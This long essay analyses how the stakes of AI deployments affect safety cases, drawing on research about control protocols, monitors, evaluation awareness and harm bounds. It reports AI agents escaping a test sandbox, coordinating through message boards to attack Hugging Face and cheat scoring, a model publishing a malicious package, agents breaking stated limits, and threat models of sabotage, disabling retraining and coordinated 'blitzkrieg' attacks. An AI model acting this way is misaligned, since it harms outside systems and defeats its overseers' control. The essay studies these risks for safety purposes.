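The remaining mistakes matter little at first, but they account for most of the bound after 100 million drafts. Faster retraining then helps little, because it reduces only the learning term. The company would need to improve the training signal, reduce the harm a single draft can do, or stop sooner. The length of a deployment is therefore part of its stakes, even if the model and its permissions never change.

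### Where the count could fail

Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument works only if each run is isolated. If the damage carried over from one run to the next, an agent taking 10 bad actions per run would reach 50 after five runs, or two and a half days. They also note that the agent might interfere with the reset that is supposed to return the count to zero. Different runs might even coordinate without communicating, because they use the same underlying model and could predict each other's actions.

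The AI's papers leave the datacentre, and resetting it would not undo their influence on the people who read them. Buhl and colleagues worry about slow sabotage through statements that are misleading but technically true. Each paper might pass the checks, while the papers together steer the company's research in the wrong direction.

Even an agent with no plan could have this effect. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that do safety research without trying to sabotage it. Much of this research involves judgements that people cannot check reliably, such as how far a test result applies outside the test, so training on human approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice. Agents with the same weights and training data are also likely to make the same mistakes. If ten studies each have a 10 percent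 chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion if their errors are independent, but 10 percent if they are always wrong together.

Such errors could lead a company to release its next model in the mistaken belief that it is safe. In most fields, later results would expose the mistake, but here the company might discover it only after the release had done serious harm. This seems to me the weakest point in the case for calling the datacentre low-stakes.

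 The agent can affect the outside world only through its results, but those results are the whole reason for running it.

Online training could also make the agent more capable, and a more capable agent might need fewer bad actions to sabotage a paper. If Z fell from 50 to 12 and nothing else changed, the chance of reaching it in a single run would rise to about 30 percent. The developers would have to notice the change, but nobody can measure Z directly, and they can only estimate it by imagining how an attack might go.

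All of these numbers also depend on what counts as an action. Suppose developers count ten tool calls as one action. A run then has 1,000 actions, and if the 10 bad calls fall in 10 different actions, ε is 1 percent. But developers can no longer tell from the count how many bad calls each bad action contains. A cautious developer must assume that each could contain ten, so that five bad actions would be enough for sabotage, and the chance of at least five in a run is about 97 percent. The argument for the agent's safety then fails, even though the agent is exactly as dangerous as before.

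The company also has to follow its own rules. Buhl and colleagues suggest regular outside checks that it resets the datacentre and keeps retraining the model, and they note that the agent might try to switch the retraining off. They do not think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. One major gap is that developers cannot reliably tell whether a model is avoiding certain strategies in training so that training never reinforces them.

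Still, they think some very consequential deployments, including early systems that do essential alignment research, could be low-stakes under careful conditions. Where the stakes are high, they suggest putting several candidate actions through checks like those used in online training before the agent carries one out. They expect this to reduce the harm but not solve the problem completely.

### Safety for a limited time

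*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) offers a more general framework, which later work at the UK AI Security Institute built on. Its first concept is the macrosystem, which consists of all the AI models a developer wants to deploy, together with the supporting software and people. For OpenAI in 2024, this meant millions of copies of GPT-4, the contractors who reviewed flagged outputs and the procedures for changing the scope of the deployment. The deployment setting is everything the macrosystem interacts with, such as users, online services and physical infrastructure. The deployment window is how long the macrosystem operates in that setting.

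A developer then has to show that the chance of a catastrophe during the window is below an acceptable threshold, for example 0.1 percent. A catastrophe might mean billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and worse outcomes should have lower thresholds. The developer lists the outcomes to avoid, checks assumptions about the setting (such as whether outsiders could steal the model), and divides the macrosystem into small subsystems, such as one agent and the classifier that monitors it. The developer assesses the risk from each subsystem alone and then from subsystems acting together.

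The threshold applies to risk, which combines the size of a possible loss with its probability. Clymer and colleagues distinguish several ways to argue that the risk is low, and only some of them require low stakes. They compare the AI to a robber who might steal a diamond. The diamond is safe if the robber is an infant, and an AI that is too weak to cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting is safe in the same way. It is also safe if the robber is in jail, which corresponds to an AI that could cause a catastrophe but cannot get past the controls in this deployment. A third possibility is that the robber is free and able to steal but simply doesn't. A developer who relies on that argument has accepted that the stakes are high and is vouching for the AI's behaviour. (Clymer and colleagues add a fourth, for very advanced systems, which is to trust the word of a reliable AI adviser.)

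Only the argument from weakness is about the model alone, and it becomes less plausible as models improve. The argument from controls depends on the deployment, because it fails once someone removes the controls.

Clymer and colleagues also consider how the number of copies affects the risk. If each of n subsystems has an independent chance p of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a million subsystems, p would have to be about one in a billion to meet the 0.1 percent threshold, which is too low for any test to establish directly.

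They consider this formula too simple, because developers can react when they catch an AI trying to cause harm. Suppose the developer shuts down every copy after the first attempt it detects. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before the developer catches one. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and an 80 percent chance of being caught, the chance of a success coming first is at most 1 in 81, or about 1.2 percent, however many copies there are. To meet the threshold, the developer would also have to show that the chance of any serious attempt during the window is below about 8 percent. That is demanding, but much easier to investigate than a failure rate of one in a billion.

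Clymer and colleagues point out that the attempts are not really independent, because an AI that fails without being noticed may learn how the controls work. They suggest letting the AI practise in tests before measuring its chance of success. A shutdown rule also works only if the attempts come one at a time. Clymer and colleagues describe a "blitzkrieg", in which many AI systems misbehave at once and overwhelm the controls. If 1,000 copies make independent attempts at the same moment, each with a 1 percent chance of success, at least one is almost certain to succeed, and the same reaction from the developers would come too late to stop it.

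The length of the window matters as well. Suppose a deployment has a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each month, and a regulator renews its approval every month because the risk for the next month is acceptable. Over ten years, the chance of a catastrophe is about 11 percent. Clymer and colleagues require a new assessment before anyone extends the window, which would catch changes in the model or its setting, but the regulator would also have to track the total risk to catch this gradual accumulation. Risk also accumulates across companies. If 100 companies each run a deployment with an independent 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe is almost 10 percent.

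Counting stakes per deployment requires that a deployment can end. Developers can withdraw a model from use only if they control its weights. If they publish the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can keep running copies indefinitely and retrain them for other purposes, so there is no fixed deployment to assess and no end date.

### Before and after the release

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object to the focus on deployment. They come from safety assurance, which has produced safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and other dangerous systems for decades. In that field, a safety case starts with the first design decisions and stays in use until the system is retired. They think AI safety researchers have borrowed the name but mostly ask whether a finished model is "safe to deploy", and answer yes if tests fail to find a problem. An aircraft engine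 is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests such as firing birds at it are only part of the evidence.

Feakins and colleagues single out Clymer and colleagues' deployment window as an example because it separates the decision to release a model from the earlier decisions that shaped it. They also ask who decides which harms count, and whether a model learning the wrong goal becomes a hazard only when billions of dollars are at risk.

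The criticism is fair where a safety case relies mainly on tests of a finished model. It is less fair about what happens after release, because Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep monitoring the system and to revoke its certificate if the original argument no longer holds. It is also weak against Buhl and colleagues, whose main evidence comes from how the developers train the model. The criticism concerns the evidence for safety more than the stakes. Someone who examines an agent's access and permissions can work out how much it could destroy without knowing how it was trained, but its history matters for judging how likely it is to do so.

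A deployment also changes after it is approved. Carlucci and colleagues describe how its safeguards could weaken without anyone making an obvious mistake. Staff grant exceptions to the permission rules and delete monitoring rules that have never caught anything. The agent writes more code, while the number of human reviewers stays the same. Each adjustment is reasonable, but the same pressures lie behind all of them, so several safeguards weaken together. A model upgrade can have a similar effect immediately if the monitors are still set up for the old model.

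Strictly speaking, every such change creates a new deployment with its own stakes. Companies won't write a new safety case each time they grant a permission, so they have to decide in advance which changes call for a review. Stix and colleagues recommend reassessing deployments at fixed intervals and whenever the risk profile changes. Carlucci and colleagues suggest measures that would show when the risk profile is changing, such as the time between an alert and a response, or the number and age of exceptions to the permission rules. A company could track these without settling whether its model is aligned.

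Ending a deployment does not always end its effects. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, imagine a company that makes robots to work alongside people and wants an AI agent to write some of their code. In examining the claim that the company could shut the agent down in time, they raise the problem of the agent's code in robots already shipped. Those robots would keep running the code after the agent was shut down, so the company also needs a way to find and replace it.

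The robot company also finds it hard to judge its own deployment. It knows where its robots work and who might get hurt, but it did not train the model and knows far less than the model's developer about how the model behaves. The developer may know nothing about the robots. Barrett and colleagues conclude that customers would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, which they could build into the case for their own product, and report that frontier AI developers do not currently provide one.

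## Whether one model can be low-stakes in one deployment and high-stakes in another

A safety case for the model alone could show the robot company how the model tends to behave, but not how much harm it could do in a factory. The company might use the same model to write its newsletter, where the worst mistake would be an embarrassing sentence. If stakes belong to deployments, the model is high-stakes in the factory and low-stakes in the newsletter. The UK AI Security Institute's sketch used this by giving two copies of one model different kinds of access. Anthropic seems to think of stakes the same way. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, its August 2026 risk report lists "misalignment in high-stakes settings" as a threat, which assigns the misalignment to the model and the stakes to the setting.

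The best-known argument of this kind, in Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), is about safety in general. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can ask whether an AI is safe without specifying a context. Their main example is phishing. An email that asks someone to open an attachment before a deadline is ordinary if the attachment is a project plan, but part of a crime if it is malware. The model writes the same text in both cases and has no access to the attachment. A developer could ensure that the model never helped with phishing only by stopping it from writing emails.

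Narayanan and Kapoor focus mainly on misuse and think the argument applies less strongly to accidents. Even within misuse, they make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as child sexual abuse material. They first listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that the model cannot detect whether the subject consented.

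Their argument depends on what the model cannot see. The parallel argument about stakes does not, so it also covers accidents. A model that deletes a database may ruin the owner if it is the live version but does no harm if it is a practice copy, even when the model knows which one it is working on.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong in the model itself and others in the surrounding system or the context of use. O'Keefe finds blanket statements that exclude either approach unhelpful. This is a claim about where to put safety measures, and it is compatible with stakes that vary between deployments. If a developer could make a model unable to write working malicious software, that would reduce the most harm it could do in many deployments at once. One model can have very different stakes in different deployments only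 if it is capable enough to do serious harm in at least one of them.

A model's behaviour also varies between deployments. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) write a deployed system's behaviour as B = f(M, S, C). M is the model's weights, S is the scaffolding (the prompts, memory, tools and interface around the model), and C is the context, which includes the users and the oversight. They imagine two clinical systems that use the same model, so no test of the weights alone could tell them apart. When someone asks about a drug interaction, one answers immediately, while the other first asks about the patient's history, medications and allergies.

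However, the two systems might have the same stakes. If a nurse acts on every recommendation, one wrong answer from either system could kill a patient, and the extra questions only make a wrong answer less likely. The stakes fall if a pharmacist checks each recommendation before anyone acts on it.

Vishwarupe and colleagues also tested whether the same scaffolding has the same effect on different models. They combined three models with four sets of instructions, and blinded raters scored 180 conversations. One set, meant to help users check the model's answers, raised Claude Opus 4.7's score for doing so from 0.42 to 2.00, the top of the scale, but GPT-4o's score stayed at 0.33. The study is small, with about 15 conversations per combination, and the score doesn't measure harm. Still, the result suggests that if a company swaps the model in an approved deployment and keeps everything else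 the same, users could get less help checking its answers. Standard tests would probably miss this, since none of the 16 benchmarks that Vishwarupe and colleagues examined measures whether a model helps users check its output.

### When a forbidden action is available

Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, show the effect of access more directly in *The Missing Boundary*. They ran five models through 1,800 simulated tasks in an environment called FORGE-BENCH. The tasks were legitimate, such as sorting a mailbox or preparing to reverse a faulty software update. The agent could always finish safely, if necessary by reporting that it was stuck or asking for approval.

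In the main part of the study, the researchers ran 1,200 trials over six kinds of task and independently varied three things: whether the agent was under pressure, such as a deadline; whether its history was replaced with a summary that kept its goal but left out its limits, such as an instruction not to delete any messages; and whether it had a tool for doing something forbidden. They counted a violation only if the agent carried out an unauthorised action that had an effect in the simulated world.

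Pressure made little difference, raising the violation rate from 14.5 to 17.7 percent. The other two factors mattered much more, as these rates show (300 runs in each cell):

| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Agent still has its limits | 0% | 9.3% |
| Agent has lost its limits | 0% | 55% |

A violation requires carrying out a forbidden action, and none was available in those 600 runs, so even a model trying to do damage would have scored zero. The zeros show how access affects the stakes, but they don't measure the model's dispositions. Ying and colleagues also found that agents skipped a required check, confirmation or wait in 30.6 percent of the 1,200 runs, almost twice the share that ended in a violation. Many of these lapses did no harm only because no forbidden action was available.

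The researchers then tried ten new kinds of task, always with pressure and a forbidden action available. Agents that had lost their limits committed violations in 62 percent of 250 runs, with rates from 30 to 92 percent depending on the model. When the researchers repeated the tasks with the limits intact, there were no violations in another 250 runs. Shortening the agent's history was not a problem in itself. In four of these kinds of task, agents committed no violations after receiving a summary that kept their limits, but violations in 87 percent of runs after one that left them out. (These four had the highest violation rates of the ten, so 87 percent is not typical.)

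The first six kinds of task show that an agent with dangerous permissions can be unsafe even when it remembers its instructions. The 9.3 percent in the table represents 28 runs, and the published rates for each task and model imply that all 28 came from the same task. The agent had to recover a missing file using only its own project's resources, and to report that it was blocked if this failed. With the limits intact and the forbidden action available, DeepSeek V4 Flash and MiniMax M2.7 went outside the project in all ten of their runs, while two of the other models never did.

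Even the clean record on the ten new tasks doesn't rule out rare failures. An agent that broke its limits in 1 percent of such runs would have an 8 percent chance of completing 250 runs without a violation.

An agent's permissions affect how much harm it can do, while its instructions affect how likely it is to do harm. A company can therefore lower the stakes without changing the model by removing a tool it doesn't want the agent to use. If it only instructs the agent not to use the tool, the stakes stay high, and the risk can jump mid-task when the software shortens the agent's history and the instruction is lost.

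### A test that was not isolated

Removing a permission lowers the stakes only if the agent cannot get it back. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The agents worked in sandboxes, virtual computers that developers isolate from other systems. OpenAI had not given the agents internet access or a way to communicate with one another. If the isolation had held, the worst outcome would have been a misleading test result.

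Instead, the agents got around the isolation and reached the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they broke into parts of the company's own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, which evaluates AI systems, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research and found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, and they joined the attack even though they recognised in their reasoning that it was outside their assignment.

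The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI systems they describe as often unreliable for much of the reading, so their figures are approximate. They did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, and the evidence about them comes from the company.

OpenAI had tested the sandbox, but the agents combined several previously unknown flaws. To find out what its models could do, the company ran the test without many of the protections its products have. It also did not use the monitors that check models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, although it already used them on most of its internal coding agents. In later experiments, the standard ChatGPT software and instructions could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also found that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

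The first of these findings supports Narayanan and Kapoor, since a model that is dangerous in one setting may behave far better in another. But the incident also shows how an assumption about stakes can make a setting more dangerous. Removing safeguards from a test is reasonable if the agents cannot affect the outside world. Once the isolation failed, OpenAI had capable agents with access to real systems and fewer protections than an ordinary chatbot.

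The harm bound ρ was high from the beginning because the agents could escape. A developer who calculates ρ from the agents' official permissions will underestimate it if the agents can obtain others. Isolation also has to be stronger for a more capable model, so the same sandbox can be low-stakes for one model and high-stakes for its successor.

The correction delay was also longer than anyone had planned. OpenAI says that in late May an internal team noticed an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the people responding did not understand how the agents had been communicating. They rebuilt the affected service, which incidentally erased the message board, and the tests resumed. The agents soon set up another board. A security alert on 19 July, about seven weeks after the first warning, finally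 led to the investigation that uncovered the whole affair.

One of the models involved also gives a real example of different stakes in different jobs. Ryan Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood Research member of the team, estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity. Most of the rest came from a model that OpenAI used only internally. METR then used GPT-5.6 Sol to search the agents' transcripts for evidence of tampering. In this second job, a mistake could mislead the investigators but could not break into another company. (It was not an entirely harmless job either, since a misaligned model could have used it to cover up what other copies had done.)

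A setting can also have unexpectedly high stakes because nobody isolated it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

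A company that calls a deployment low-stakes because the AI is isolated should have evidence that the AI really is isolated. It should also ask what would happen if the isolation failed, and keep its monitors running even where it expects them to find nothing.

### Links between deployments

Two deployments can start out separate and become connected later. An assistant that only drafts emails in January may be paying invoices by June. Memory can also connect deployments. A bad answer usually affects only one user if the assistant starts each conversation afresh, but it may influence the work of other copies for months if the assistant keeps notes they can read.

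Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* considers how dangerous behaviour could spread in this way. A model might behave well in nearly all situations but adopt a harmful aim in a few that pre-release tests did not cover. It could then pass this aim on to other copies of itself, deliberately or not, through shared code, memory files or text on the internet. As an example, Redwood Research points to a period when xAI's chatbot Grok often called itself "MechaHitler" on X.

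The agents in the OpenAI test influenced one another much more directly. OpenAI describes one agent that hesitated because its task did not include harming a real company's infrastructure. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. But METR found that more than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in.

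Redwood Research thinks current AIs are quite unlikely to be able to spread a lasting hostile aim throughout a company, because they are not reliable enough, stealthy enough or good enough at long-term planning. It expects the danger to grow as models improve and companies give them more access and memory. Of the company reports it reviewed, only Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos explicitly discussed this risk, and its overall risk assessment did not mention it.

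This kind of spread is easy to miss when counting stakes. Suppose a harmless-looking writing assistant leaves a bad instruction in a file that an agent with access to payments will later read. Under Christiano's definition, the assistant's decision has low stakes, because an aligned payments agent would ignore the instruction. Someone who assesses the writing assistant as a separate deployment will also miss the danger, since the assistant has no access to money. To catch it, the assessor would have to treat the two as one deployment, whose stakes are at least as high as those of the payments agent alone.

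Online training can create the same kind of link. If developers train a model on its users' emails and then install the updated weights in the payments agent, the payments agent will inherit any bad habits the model has learned. Keeping separate weights for the two jobs would prevent this, although each model would then learn from less data.

If the developer of a low-stakes email service publishes the model's weights, the service remains low-stakes because nothing about it has changed. But the developer can no longer claim that the model is low-stakes in all its deployments, because other people can deploy it without asking and remove any monitoring or restrictions that made the original service safe.

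Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that closed models have an advantage, because their developers can monitor requests and look for misuse afterwards. This is easier than building a model that recognises misuse immediately, since hundreds of requests from one account reveal more than any single request. They suggest requiring everyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor and report misuse. This rule would help with commercial hosts but would be hard to enforce against someone who runs a published model on private hardware.

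They also argue that the difference between open and closed models may be small where the main defences lie outside the model. An email scanner, for example, can block a phishing message whichever model wrote it. They therefore judge a release by how much risk it adds to the risk from existing models and other tools. In 2024 they said open models added little risk in automated searches for software vulnerabilities. That judgement now looks out of date, given what agents did in the OpenAI test and the company's prediction that open-source models will soon have comparable capabilities. Their method still makes sense, but its result can change after a release.

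### Good behaviour where nothing is at stake

Even if two deployments are completely separate, a company may want to use its experience with one to judge the other. Suppose a model has drafted 10 million emails without a serious failure. If the emails are independent and representative of future ones, the company can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about one in three million. The company might then be tempted to let the model make payments.

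The emails provide some evidence about how the model would handle payments. If it often misread names or numbers, the company would probably have noticed. But the model may be able to detect that a payments system gives it opportunities that an email draft does not. If its behaviour depends on this difference, another 10 million good drafts would add little evidence about how it would handle payments.

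A developer has to limit the harm an untrusted model can do during a test, but a useful deployment usually gives the model some power to affect the world. A capable model could look for that difference. It could behave well whenever it was unsure if it was being tested, and misbehave only in situations that no safe test could reproduce, so it would not need to recognise every test.

*Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* points out that developers cannot directly measure whether a model recognises a real deployment without deploying it, which they should not do until they know it is safe. The post proposes a partial solution in which trusted people, with help from language models, try to distinguish tests from deployments. If they can't tell them apart, a model with roughly the abilities of a human expert probably can't either. According to the post,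 sufficiently superhuman models would probably still succeed. This limit is a concern in computer security, where agents have already found flaws in a sandbox that its developers had tested.

There is evidence that models sometimes act on what they believe about their situation. In a set of simulations, Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment* (2025) found that Claude misbehaved less when it said it was in a test and more when it said the situation was real. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment in which a model's covert behaviour increased after researchers removed its reasoning about being in a test.

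But believing that a situation is a test can also make a model behave worse. In the incident with the malicious package, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation while it was attacking real systems. Anthropic later replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but continued the attack until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic doubts that the model sincerely believed it was in a simulation, since other copies were much more likely to interpret the same evidence as coming from a real system.

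A developer therefore cannot assume that a test will always make a model look safer, or always less safe, than it is in deployment. A model may behave unusually well in a test because it expects someone to be watching, or it may take risks because it thinks nothing it does will matter. A model that takes risks and only claims to think this will look the same as one that really thinks it.

Anthropic ran into this difficulty when it rebuilt the incident as a simulation to test its newer models. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30 percent. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 seem to be an improvement, but they took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the result does not show what they would have done in a real one. Anthropic acknowledges this and says that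 designing tests that represent how an AI will behave in deployment is an open research problem.

*Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* surveys several ways to reduce the gap, including making tests more like real use and keeping information about tests out of the training data. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* reports an experiment on a model that researchers had trained to behave differently when it recognised a test. Changing the model's internal activity while it ran made it act as if it were deployed. This is encouraging, but the researchers could check the result because they had trained the difference into the model and knew how it would behave outside a test. Developers of an ordinary model don't have that knowledge to check against.

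Real deployments also differ from one another, so more realistic tests would not solve the whole problem. *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* contrasts a model that gives movie advice with one that assists the Pentagon. Both are real deployments, but a model with harmful aims would have far more to gain from misbehaving at the Pentagon. Years of good movie advice might therefore be no better evidence of how a model would behave there than a good laboratory test.

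A cautious company could extend a model's access in small steps and check its behaviour after each one. This should work well for ordinary mistakes, which are likely to show up while the harm they do is still small. It is less reliable if the model's behaviour depends on its opportunities. Redwood Research finds it somewhat reasonable to argue that a new deployment is safe because earlier ones showed no sign of spreading misalignment, provided the earlier deployments were representative, but considers the argument weaker when the new model is more capable. A misaligned AI might not try anything until it has a good opportunity, so a clean record could mean only that the company had not yet given it enough access to make an attempt worthwhile.

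## Counting stakes per period: crises and rapid AI progress

An attempt can also become worthwhile while the model, its permissions and the people who check its work all stay the same. Suppose an agent schedules a bank's outgoing payments. In an ordinary week, the worst it can do with one batch is delay it by a day, so the bank loses some interest and has to apologize. In a week when depositors already doubt the bank, the same delay may help bring it down, because customers who cannot get their money will tell other customers.

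A period here is a stretch of calendar time in which the state of the world makes the same AI actions more or less dangerous, such as a war, a financial panic or years of unusually fast AI progress. Nobody chooses when a bank run starts or ends, whereas an assessor sets the dates of a deployment window. A bad period can raise the harm that one action does (ρ) or the number of actions AIs take before anyone can correct them (k). It can also give AIs new options, such as seizing power.

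### A false alarm during a crisis

Nuclear early warning provides a precedent. Anthony Barrett's *False Alarms, True Dangers?* describes how a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could begin if one country mistook a training exercise, a weather phenomenon or a malfunction for the start of an attack. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) models this risk mathematically. The model combines Poisson processes, which describe events that happen at random moments but at some average rate, with fault trees, which work backwards from a disaster to the combinations of failures that could cause it.

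There is little data for such a model. In their *Appendix and Supplement*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler assume that the relevant systems and procedures have been in use since about 1975. They found little public information on how often American officers held conferences to assess a possible attack, or on the Soviet and Russian equivalents. Nobody has data on the last step, from false alarm to launch, because it has never happened.

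The danger of a false alarm depends heavily on when it occurs, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose serious false alarms occur at an average rate of four a year, whatever the political situation, and one week of the year is a crisis. In a calm week, an alarm has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to a launch, because the officers on duty assume that something is broken. In the crisis week they half expect an attack, and the chance is 1 in 100. The expected number of launches is then about 0.00004 for the 51 calm weeks combined and about 0.0008 for the crisis week. The crisis week accounts for about 95 percent of the year's risk, although the sensors are as reliable then as in any other week.

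Christiano's definition of stakes works well in this case because using it doesn't require assuming that the generals will be calm. If an AI reads the sensors and reports whether an attack is under way, the stakes of a false report are roughly the chance that people respond by launching, multiplied by everything they would destroy. On these figures, the stakes of the same false report are a thousand times higher in the crisis week.

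The two countries could reduce the danger by lowering their level of alert part of the time, which would make them less likely to mistake a false alarm for an attack. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, where the three researchers worked, reports that this reduced the risk of inadvertent war in the model, but calls for further analysis of its effect on other risks, including deliberate nuclear war. With the figures above, a country that stood down in all 51 calm weeks could remove at most 5 percent of the risk, and it would least want to stand down in the remaining week. Companies that use AI agents may have the same difficulty, since a bank needs its payments agent most when customers are rushing to withdraw their money.

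A crisis can also change how AIs behave. Joe Carlsmith (2024) points out in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* that a war, natural disaster or other breakdown of the social order could change the incentives of many AI agents at once by making an attempt to grab power more likely to succeed. The agents would not have to communicate, since each could respond to the same news.

Carlsmith also quotes an earlier passage in which Christiano predicts that an unrecoverable catastrophe would probably occur in a period of heightened vulnerability, such as a conflict between states or a serious cyberattack. In Christiano's account, a few automated systems fail in response to a local shock. Their failures make the shock larger, which pushes more systems into situations unlike those in their training, and those systems start to fail too. Some of the AIs in this story are seeking influence, but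 ordinary distribution shift could be enough to cause the chain reaction.

Online training is the usual remedy for distribution shift, but it may come too late in a crisis. If developers need 30 days to retrain a model and the crisis lasts a week, the model operates throughout the crisis with only its training from calm times. (A model that fails only in a crisis could have a perfect record until then.) In a two-year war, developers can use what they learn in the first month during the other 23.

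A crisis can raise both the stakes and the chance of a bad action. If bad actions become a thousand times more harmful and ten times more common, the expected harm rises ten-thousandfold.

### More decisions before anyone can correct them

The correction delay k counts decisions, while developers usually plan in days. Suppose that a company needs 30 days to notice a problem with its agents, understand it and retrain them. If the agents take 10,000 actions a day, k is 300,000. If the company later runs more and faster agents that take a million actions a day, k is 30 million, although nobody has become slower at correcting anything. With ρ fixed at $20, the limit on the damage before correction rises a hundredfold:

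| | Before the speed-up | After the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Actions a day | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Days to correct | 30 | 30 |
| Correction delay k | 300,000 | 30 million |
| ρk, if ρ is $20 | $6 million | $600 million |

To get back to $6 million, the company would have to correct problems in 7.2 hours. Cursor can retrain its coding model faster than that, but the other steps in correcting a problem often take longer. At a million actions a day, the seven weeks between OpenAI's first warning about its agents and a full investigation would leave time for 49 million actions.

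The hundredfold rise is an upper limit because it assumes that the additional actions can do as much harm as the original ones. An agent that tests the same piece of code 100 times as often cannot do 100 times as much damage to it. The rise is more realistic when each action affects someone new, as a payment or a message to a customer does.

Christiano's long-run guarantee is of little use at either speed, because it is empty for the first k² decisions. Making k² decisions takes about 25,000 years at 10,000 actions a day and about 2.5 million years at a million a day. For agents like these, developers would do better to monitor ρk or to find evidence that the worst case is very unlikely.

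Correction might speed up as well, because AI monitors can read a million actions about as easily as AI agents can take them. But the work that depends on people would take as long as before. If 27 of the 30 days are work that AI can do a hundred times faster, and people spend the other three reading the findings and agreeing on a change, the whole process would take about 3.3 days. k would still be about 3.3 million, 11 times what it was before the speed-up. The company could remove most of the remaining delay only by letting AIs make the decisions that people used to make, and those AIs would then need oversight of their own.

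### The speed-up at Anthropic

Progress at Anthropic has already sped up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of the change was due to AI. A small METR team spent 11 weeks on the assessment, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). The team studied data on computing power and staff, as well as internal test results for released and unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

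METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

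Those ranges are wide, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers accelerate. The tests also have answers that a computer can grade, and *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that progress on messier work may have been slower. But METR was confident that growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration, and it tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up.

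Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes that share. Researchers need computing power for experiments, separate from the power used to train the final model. If AI makes researchers faster, a sensible company buys more computing power for experiments so that they don't have to wait for results. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by research computing power to the power 0.45. Doubling labour alone then speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.46, while doubling both speeds it up by a factor of 2. On this accounting, AI's share of the acceleration is less than half. This strengthens the policy case for limiting research computing power, but it matters less for stakes, because the pace of progress is the same either way.

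A doubling of progress may also understate how much more work gets done during a correction delay. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster researchers would have to work to double progress. Progress comes from training computing power as well as better algorithms, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Better algorithms depend mainly on labour and experiments. If the two matter about equally and experiments do not speed up, labour has to rise by the square of two to three, or roughly four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

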